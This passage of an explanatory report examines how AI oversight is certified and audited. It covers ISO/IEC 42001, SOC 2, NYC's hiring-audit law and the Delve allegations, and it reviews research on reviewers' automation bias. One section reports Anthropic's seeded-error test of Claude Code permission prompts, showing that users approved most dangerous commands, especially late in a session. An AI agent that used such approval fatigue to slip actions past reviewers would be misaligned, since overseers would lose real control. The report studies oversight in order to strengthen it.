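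Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* lists the records that organisations typically keep under the standard, such as impact assessments, competence records, event logs and internal audit reports. A company could add the results of seeded-error tests to these records. The standard also has clauses on setting AI objectives and on measurement, so the claims company could set an objective of catching 90 per cent of planted errors. A certifier could then ask for the results and what the company did about them. But the company chooses its own objectives, and it would be easier to promise that all reviewers will complete their training.

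The certificate attests that the organisation's management system met the standard, within a stated scope, when the certifier checked it. The claims company could limit that scope to the team that configures its software and leave out the office where the reviewers work. BSI, the British standards body, cautions that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation". Before giving a vendor credit for its certificate, a buyer should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability.

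### The rules for certifiers

ISO writes standards but leaves certification to separate bodies. In July 2025 it published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Under that general standard, a certifier first checks whether the organisation is ready, mainly from its documents, and then audits how the system works in practice. The certifier returns at least once a year and repeats the full assessment every three years.

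BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because AI certification is a new market. An auditor who has only worked on information security may not think to ask how a model fails or what its reviewers can see. ISO/IEC 42006 should make such auditors less common, but even a competent auditor assesses the organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch.

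More specific standards may help eventually. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the AIQI Consortium says that technical experts can support auditors of AI systems and that it expects new drafts to cover measures for human-in-the-loop safeguards. For now, a certifier who wants to know how many errors reviewers catch has to rely on a test the company has chosen to run.

### The NIST framework and IEEE 3119

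The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. A vendor that describes itself as "aligned with NIST" is therefore only attesting to its own alignment.

Some of the framework's wording is nevertheless useful for oversight. Under the framework, organisations should document the limits of the AI's knowledge and how people can oversee its output, and should define and assess operators' proficiency with the system. They should also regularly assess the "effectiveness of existing controls", including reports of errors, under Measure 1.2. Human review is a control, so a serious assessment would measure how many errors reviewers catch. However, a company could discuss the matter at a quarterly meeting and record that as an assessment. A buyer can check which was done by asking for the latest assessment and its figures.

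In the IEEE 3119 procurement process, buyers evaluate the vendor and the product separately. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate belongs in the vendor evaluation because it covers how the company manages AI in general. It does not replace trying out the product, which an agency could have its own reviewers do during the product evaluation. But an auditor who checks only whether the agency completed each step would again be checking only process.

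### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to include the others. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and results.

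A report on security alone may show that the model developer protects claimants' medical records, but not whether anyone checks the AI's recommendations. Human review fits better under processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes information completely and accurately. Even a report on processing integrity covers human review only if the developer includes it in its description of controls.

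A buyer with a Type II report can look up how the auditor tested the review control. If the auditor "inspected a sample of sign-offs", the report contains the same kind of evidence as the log of claim 0418. The buyer learns more about whether the reviewers catch errors if the auditor inspected the results of monthly seeded-error tests.

### European standards for the AI Act

The EU plans to use technical standards to fill in the details of the AI Act. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requested and has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A harmonised standard for Article 14, on human oversight, could settle much of what "effectively oversee" means in practice.

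The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their draft standard on human oversight, logging and transparency, prEN 18229-1, was still unfinished at the end of 2025. The Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not fill this gap, even though it is now also a European standard (SIST, 2026). European adoption does not in itself create the legal presumption. The ISO standard also concerns how an organisation manages AI, while Article 14 concerns how a provider designs a particular system. A vendor's ISO certificate therefore does not prove that its system complies with Article 14.

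A finished European standard would also leave deployers to work out how to meet their staffing duties under Article 26, because the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements for the system.

### New York City's mandated audits

New York City has gone further than most governments by requiring employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, they must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day. Although the law concerns bias, whether it applies depends on how much discretion the tool's users have.

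New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection settled the law's scope in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), after two earlier drafts and two public hearings. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the rule, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

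Under New York's law, an employer needs an audit if it gives an AI score a weight of 40 per cent and the CV and interview 30 per cent each. It does not need one if it declares all three equally important, even if its recruiters keep choosing whoever has the highest AI score. Like the US federal and UK rules, this gives organisations a reason to overstate the human's role. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

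#### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined how employers had responded. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students searched for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked the findings and invited employers to correct mistakes.

Wright and colleagues found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice. The rest did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was outside the scope, or might have put the report where nobody could find it. They call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how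 many do not.

Of the 26 employers that responded, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study had published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. These limits make the exact rates uncertain, but a larger sample would not solve the main problem, because only the employer knows how its recruiters use the score.

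#### What the audits measured

The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.42 divided by 0.50, or 0.84. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result.

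Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. They doubt that the tools are this good. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Publishing a bad result can expose an employer to a discrimination claim, which may cost far more than a fine for publishing nothing.

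Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered every published audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Many audits lacked data on candidates' sex or race, which can change the result. If the example had included another 40 applicants who left their sex blank, and all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.6 instead of 0.84.

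Gerchick and colleagues also found that the required measures often did not match how employers use the tools. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, the ratio for women at that stage is 0.25. The city also lets employers pool data from companies that hire for different kinds of job, which can hide a problem in one of them. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports a Stanford study in which tools passed bias audits but still discriminated by race and role.

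The most important gap for human oversight is that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole decision process, including the people in it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). Recruiters might correct a biased tool or make a fair tool's results worse, and an auditor who examines only the tool cannot detect either. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by stressing its recruiters' judgement, while an employer that commissions an audit need not have that judgement examined.

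#### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting.

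DCWP staff judged statistical reports without the expert help available to them, because the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also declined to fully investigate the 17 potential violations, so it remains unclear how many were real. A buyer that files a vendor's certificate without reading its scope similarly fails to use information it already has.

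The city relied mainly on complaints, and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that it received only two in two years. The comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's hotline, and only three were routed correctly. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. In its guidance, DCWP also asks people to give the name and type of the tool, which a candidate who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

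DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to use more interviews and demonstrations of the tools. These could be valuable because an inspector who watches recruiters at work can see how much weight they give the score. DCWP refused to research why there were so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them.

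According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), DCWP has since gained a new commissioner (Sam Levine), more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. Better enforcement should uncover more missing audits, but employers can still avoid the requirement by overstating their recruiters' role, unless inspectors check what the recruiters do.

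### Reports without real tests

Auditors sometimes issue reports without doing the tests behind them. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found systematic evidence that regulated firms and third-party auditors reported false and fabricated data. In March 2026, an anonymous writer made similar allegations about compliance reports for technology companies.

In *Delve*, the writer DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of selling "fake compliance". IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the accusation that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 reports and for certificates under ISO 27001, the information security standard, and sent customers to audit firms that approved the results without proper checks. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000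 for a package of several reports and certificates.

The allegations rest largely on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft audit reports. Many of the drafts allegedly already contained the auditor's conclusions and test results. Development Corporate reports that 99.8 per cent of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical passages, including the same grammatical errors. Delve also allegedly invented evidence for employees whom its clients had not enrolled in time.

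Delve denied generating the reports. According to Captain Compliance, Delve later left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the allegations but found them specific enough to take seriously.

Identical passages may show only that the auditors used a common template, since much of a SOC 2 report is standard wording. Test results written before the test would be far more serious, although the leaked documents were drafts and an auditor could in principle have done the work afterwards. If Delve is right that it did not generate the reports, the audit firms would have to explain how they reached their conclusions. Which company was at fault matters little to a customer that relied on a worthless report, and IANS warns that the customer may also bear the liability.

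In *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, Chio (2026), a chief executive in the industry, sees the scandal as evidence of a gap between a report and the vendor's real practices. A company can produce a convincing log of human review without fabricating anything, because a reviewer's signature looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the case.

### What a certificate is worth to a buyer

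Certification still benefits oversight. A company that prepares for ISO/IEC 42001 has to decide who is responsible for its AI, keep records of staff competence and let an outsider examine these arrangements regularly. This could reveal that nobody is checking the AI's outputs because the buyer, contractor and developer each assume that another is doing so.

Records also help after something has gone wrong. Suppose the claimant in case 0418 appeals. With a good log, the claims company can find out which version of the AI read the certificate, search for other claims with the same misread date and correct them. Without a log, it would have to wait for each claimant to complain. The log can reduce how long the error harms people and show how many it affected, even though it did not help the reviewer catch the error.

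A certificate is a reasonable minimum requirement for large or sensitive contracts, although it may exclude small firms that cannot afford one. The requirement becomes harmful if the buyer stops asking questions once a vendor has a certificate, a risk that research on symbolic compliance examines in more detail. A buyer that awards ten points for certification and none for evidence about reviewers gives vendors a strong incentive to spend their money on the certificate.

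Buyers can also commission their own audit, as the EU model clauses allow. An auditor whom the buyer chooses and pays has less reason to please the vendor. If the contract sets a minimum catch rate, the auditor can plant errors like the one in claim 0418 and count how many the reviewers catch in their 72 seconds.

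## What human reviewers catch and miss

An auditor who plants errors in a reviewer's queue learns about only one company and one system. Researchers have run similar tests on doctors, software testers and others, which give a buyer some idea of what to expect. Most results are discouraging, but reviewers do better under some conditions.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned risk scores used in US criminal justice and child welfare. He found them through searches, academic articles and news stories, so they are not a random sample. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement on an individual prediction or decision, which is narrower than monitoring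 a whole system.

| What the policy does | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token reviewer is enough to escape the restriction |
| Emphasises human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People tend to follow bad advice and override good advice |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's facial recognition law | The policies do not define "meaningful", and its usual ingredients seldom improve decisions |

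Green mainly argues that people cannot do what these policies require. Police in London, for example, believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several US jurisdictions departed from their algorithm's advice, they often did so to detain defendants whom it had recommended releasing. Green thinks the task itself is badly conceived, because agencies adopt algorithms for predicting better than their staff and then expect the same staff to spot the algorithms' mistakes.

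Green also claims that the policies legitimise flawed tools. Officials and vendors can advertise an algorithm's accuracy, yet point to the human reviewer when someone questions its safety and blame the reviewer if it fails. His clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a decision.

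The evidence for this second claim is weaker. Green shows that courts and agencies cite human oversight when they defend their tools, but not that they would have rejected those tools without it.

### Replies to Green

Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, agrees that reviewers are often unreliable but argues that governments should keep them where tests show that they prevent harm. He cites a field study of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff overrode many of the tool's erroneous recommendations. Green cites the same study as an exception to the general pattern. Results from one agency cannot show how common such success is, but they do show that caseworkers can catch errors in real cases.

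Green rejects simply abandoning human oversight and wants agencies to produce evidence that it works before they adopt a tool, so Walter is not quite right to present Green as wanting to abandon it altogether. Both would therefore have governments test their reviewers. Walter's basic test compares outcomes under human oversight with those the algorithm would have produced alone, so it counts the errors that reviewers introduce as well as those they correct.

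In *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*, Gillis (2022) wants regulators to assess the person and the algorithm together. She points out that a fair algorithm can still lead to unfair decisions if people respond to its advice in a biased way. She considers it an open question whether requiring human discretion achieves its purpose.

Green's argument is strongest for predictions. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will offend again, so assessing a risk score is at least as hard as making the prediction. Many errors in benefit claims are easier to check. In claim 0418, for example, anyone who opened the medical certificate could have seen the right end date. Research supports this distinction. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*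 cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

### People and AI together

Reviewers also add more when they are better at the task than the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. It expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. People working with AI scored 0.23 lower on average than whichever of the two did better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, within these results, the combination gained 0.46 when the human was stronger and lost 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

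Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a review that AI agents carry out and keep updating. It contained 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Results varied widely between experiments, and the AI agents may have made mistakes that the small human checks did not catch.

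*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which researchers gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let half the physicians use a language model. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with the model and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model evidently did not take full advantage of its better answers.

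A buyer therefore cannot assume that adding a person to a good system will make its decisions more accurate. But these experiments mostly measure average performance, and a reviewer may still be worthwhile if the few errors they catch are the most harmful.

### When the advice is wrong

Average scores can hide how reviewers perform when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The AI was simulated, and its 30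 per cent error rate was probably higher than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures do not predict performance in a clinic.

More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

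The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7). They also chose the right leading diagnosis less often, in 76.1 per cent of cases compared with 90.5 per cent for the others. The effect on the three flawed cases was probably larger, because the scores cover all six cases. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

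These physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. The reviewers in the claims example have about a minute, although checking a date is easier than diagnosing a patient.

Better AI can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with higher-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. A buyer that replaces a mediocre system with a good one should therefore test its reviewers again, since they may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

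### Explanations, training and time

Buyers often ask vendors for explanations of the AI's outputs, hoping they will help reviewers. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Both findings can be true, because if an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, an explanation that persuades people to accept everything will raise their average score while making them miss more of its errors. The association in *AutoAnalysis* is exploratory, and other features of those experiments may account for it.

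People can recognise a problem without being able to correct it. Walter describes an online experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton, in which people received advice from a biased algorithm. A simple explanation of the algorithm helped more of them identify the bias, but their decisions did not improve on average. Feedback on their past decisions improved both their ability to identify the bias and their decisions. Walter expects feedback to work best where the task, the algorithm and the reviewer stay the same. A claims company could provide it by telling reviewers which planted errors they missed, though it would have to start again after each major update.

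Records of an AI's steps have a similar weakness. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 participants, on an AI agent that browses the web for its user. In one task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

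The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. With 12 participants, the estimates are rough, but the results give a buyer reason to doubt that the summaries of processing steps in GSA's draft clause would be enough for reviewers to find errors.

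A warning about a particular case may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show which part of the display helped, and a traffic light could mislead reviewers if all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

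Reviewers can also decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Green and *Trusting the Tool* both cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance. The drawback is that the reviewer has to do the work that the buyer wanted the AI to save. A company could reserve this method for its most serious decisions, such as stopping a payment altogether.

Training has some effect on automation bias, but Green cites research showing that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. In the Pakistani trial, physicians were still susceptible after 20 hours of training, though the trial doesn't show whether the training helped, since every participant had taken it. Subject knowledge also helps, as the more experienced radiologists showed, but it doesn't eliminate the bias either.

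None of these experiments varied the time per case, so a buyer cannot use them to estimate how many errors reviewers would catch in one minute instead of eight. Poland's public employment service provides some field evidence.

### Job-seeker profiles in Poland

Staff in Poland's employment offices could change the category, or profile, that the algorithm gave a job seeker, but they had to enter a reason. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) reports ministry figures for the first six months. Staff accepted the algorithm's profile in 99.4 per cent of cases. More than half of staff (51.7 per cent) never changed a profile, and in 32 per cent of offices nobody did.

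The algorithm was not good enough to justify so much agreement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that it used unreliable data and a misapplied statistical model. They could not calculate how many profiles were wrong, because nobody had established the right profile for each person.

Their 2019 survey covered one randomly chosen member of staff in each of 190 offices. It asked what they did when a profile seemed wrong to them:

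| Response when the profile seemed wrong | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| Always changed it | 18% |
| Usually changed it | 40% |
| Changed it about half the time | 9% |
| Usually left it | 24% |
| Never changed it | 9% |

A third of the staff therefore usually or always left a profile unchanged when they thought it was wrong. Like the EDPS, AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* points to a lack of time, and adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. These staff had already noticed the error, so automation bias does not explain why they left it, and warnings or better explanations would have done little to help. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professional practice and technology all affected how staff oversaw it.

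### Permission prompts in AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents do the same task at a faster pace. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most commands are probably safe, so that figure alone does not show that users are careless.

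In what amounts to a large seeded-error test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

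An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the check the default in place of manual approval. The testers were also in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Even so, the decline over a session is a warning for any buyer whose reviewers approve hundreds of cases a day. Anthropic called this "approval fatigue" in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

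Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presented for approval. Some users may have changed their minds about what they wanted, so this is not an error detection rate. But it suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with a long series of small ones.

### Why an override rate proves little

Poland's staff changed 0.6 per cent of profiles, and Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of permission prompts. A low override rate can mean that the AI is usually right or that reviewers are not paying attention. The arithmetic shows why the rate cannot distinguish between them. Let *e* be the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers change, and *f* the share of right recommendations that they change. Then:

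override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The log gives the override rate, but not *e*, *c* or *f*. In the claims example, suppose the reviewers change 12 of the day's 1,200 recommendations, or 1 per cent. These three invented days would look the same in the company's monthly report, assuming that reviewers who change a wrong recommendation get it right:

| Wrong recommendations from the AI | Errors corrected | Right recommendations made wrong | Override rate | Wrong decisions sent out |
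|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 120 | 12 | 0 | 1% | 108 |
| 60 | 0 | 12 | 1% | 72 |

A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because it may come from attentive reviewers with a poor system or from reviewers who distrust a good one. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that its decisions are really automated. This suspicion is reasonable, but a minimum override rate would be a bad remedy because reviewers could meet it by changing correct recommendations. Green argues that if an algorithm needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

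The rate is still useful for deciding where to look. If the company distributes claims at random and one reviewer changes 4 per cent while another changes almost none, at least one of them is probably making mistakes. A sudden fall after a software update also deserves investigation. To find out what happened, someone has to decide a sample of the claims again or plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

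### What three reviewers can do in a day

The earlier figure of 72 seconds per case was based on an eight-hour shift without breaks. If each of the three reviewers spends six hours a day on cases, they have a combined 64,800 seconds for 1,200 recommendations, or 54 seconds per case.

Suppose a proper check takes eight minutes, including opening the certificate and comparing it with the claim and the rules. (The physicians in the 2024 trial spent about nine minutes on each written case.) Three reviewers working six hours each could then check 135 recommendations a day. Checking all 1,200 would take 160 hours, or 27 reviewers.

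The company could give every case a brief review, fully check a random sample, or fully check the cases most likely to be wrong. To compare these options, we assume that the AI makes 60 errors a day, that a brief review catches 30 per cent of the errors it covers and that a full check catches 80 per cent. We also assume that the company can rank cases by risk well enough for the 135 riskiest cases to contain half of the errors. These figures are not research findings.

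| Approach | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Assumed catch rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief review of everything | 1,200 | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Full check of a random sample | 135 | About 7 | 80% | About 5 |
| Full check of the highest-ranked cases | 135 | 30 | 80% | 24 |

Even the best of these approaches misses 36 errors a day. With 27 reviewers, the company would catch 48 errors a day if the reviewers could maintain the 80 per cent rate.

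Full checks catch more errors than the brief review only if the 135 highest-ranked cases contain at least 23 of the 60 errors, or about 38 per cent. The company could rank cases by the AI's own stated uncertainty or by disagreement between several models, as with the traffic lights in the physician trial. It could also give priority to refusals, since they do more harm to claimants than small overpayments. Reviewers would never see errors in lower-ranked cases, so the company should set aside some of the 135 places for random cases. These would catch few errors, but the company could use them to estimate the total number.

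The assumed 30 per cent catch rate for brief review may be too high. Reviewers would find about eight errors a day if they caught 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, and three if they caught 5 per cent, the rate those testers reached late in their sessions. Three is fewer than full checks of a random sample would find. Hurried reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly changed 2 per cent of the 1,140 correct recommendations, they would create about 23 errors, more than the 18 they are assumed to catch.

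If reviewers fully check 135 cases, the other 1,065 decisions go out without any human review. This would breach a contract that requires a trained reviewer to examine every recommendation. Under such a contract, the company would have to review every case briefly, even if it had measured its reviewers and knew that ranked checks would catch more errors.

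## How purchasing incentives affect the quality of oversight

A claims company may know how to catch more errors but have no financial reason to do so. Reviewers cost money every day, and the buyer rarely sees how well they work. Economic and sociological theories of similar situations help explain why a buyer may pay for the appearance of review.

### Two bids with the same answer

Suppose the agency in the claims example receives two bids. Both companies would use the same AI and have the same other costs, but one plans to employ 3 reviewers and the other 27, at $60,000 a year each. We calculate the errors each would catch from the catch rates we assumed earlier for a brief review and a full check.

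| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 3 | 27 |
| Yearly cost of reviewers | $180,000 | $1,620,000 |
| Other yearly costs | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Total yearly price | $2,180,000 | $3,620,000 |
| "Does a person review every recommendation?" | Yes | Yes |
| Errors caught each day, out of 60 | 18 | 48 |

Bid B costs $1.44 million more a year and catches about 7,500 more errors (30 a day over 250 working days), so each extra error caught costs $192. The claimant in case 0418 lost four weeks of benefit, so Bid B may well be worth the money, but the agency does not see the last row of the table.

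Now suppose the agency awards 40 of its 100 points for price. Under a common formula, the cheapest bid, Bid A, gets all 40 and the others get a proportion, which gives Bid B 24. If human oversight is worth five points, both bids get all five because both companies answered yes. Even if the agency gave Bid A nothing for oversight, Bid B would need 11 more points from elsewhere to draw level, so the company behind it will probably offer three reviewers next time.

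The economist George Akerlof described this kind of problem in 1970 using the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling them. If AI purchasing works the same way, vendors with good reviewers will cut them or stop bidding. An agency could distinguish these two bids by counting reviewers, but it still would not know whether the 27 reviewers open the medical certificates.

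### Paying for what the buyer can measure

A buyer can also make review worse by rewarding the wrong thing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled workers who divide their attention between tasks, some easy to measure and others hard. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

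In a simplified version of the model, a reviewer divides attention between speed, *t*₁, and care, *t*₂. The cost of the effort to the reviewer, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on the total. The reviewer's pay is:

*w* = α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + β

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the measured results for speed and care, α₁ and α₂ are the rates of pay for each, and β is a fixed sum. If nobody measures care, the employer cannot pay for it, so α₂ is zero. Any positive α₁ then gives the reviewer a reason to move attention from care to speed.

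Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it, and that the best contract may even be a fixed wage. For AI purchasing, the model implies that paying a company for each claim it processes, or fining it for late decisions, will make its reviews faster and less careful. Some vendors already present speed as performance. Kuehnert and colleagues found that when asked how well their AI performed, several vendors cited business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 per cent cut in the time taken to write reports.

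A fixed fee would not solve the problem on its own. Fixed wages work in the model because people will do some work without extra pay, as a conscientious reviewer might, but a company on a fixed fee still saves $60,000 for every reviewer it does not hire.

Other results in the paper are more useful to a buyer. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The claims company could therefore have one team process claims to a deadline and a separate team review them without one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite evidence that electronics firms tend to use their own sales staff instead of independent representatives when parts of the job are hard to measure. By the same reasoning, the agency might do better to employ the reviewers itself.

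### Symbols, rituals and blame

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how American employers responded to vague civil rights laws by setting up anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, and how courts came to accept these as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked. This is known as symbolic compliance. "Human oversight" is just as vague, so Edelman's theory predicts that vendors will write oversight policies and appoint responsible officers, and that buyers and courts will gradually come to treat these as the oversight itself. This can happen without bad faith, because a compliance officer can sincerely believe that a good policy protects claimants.

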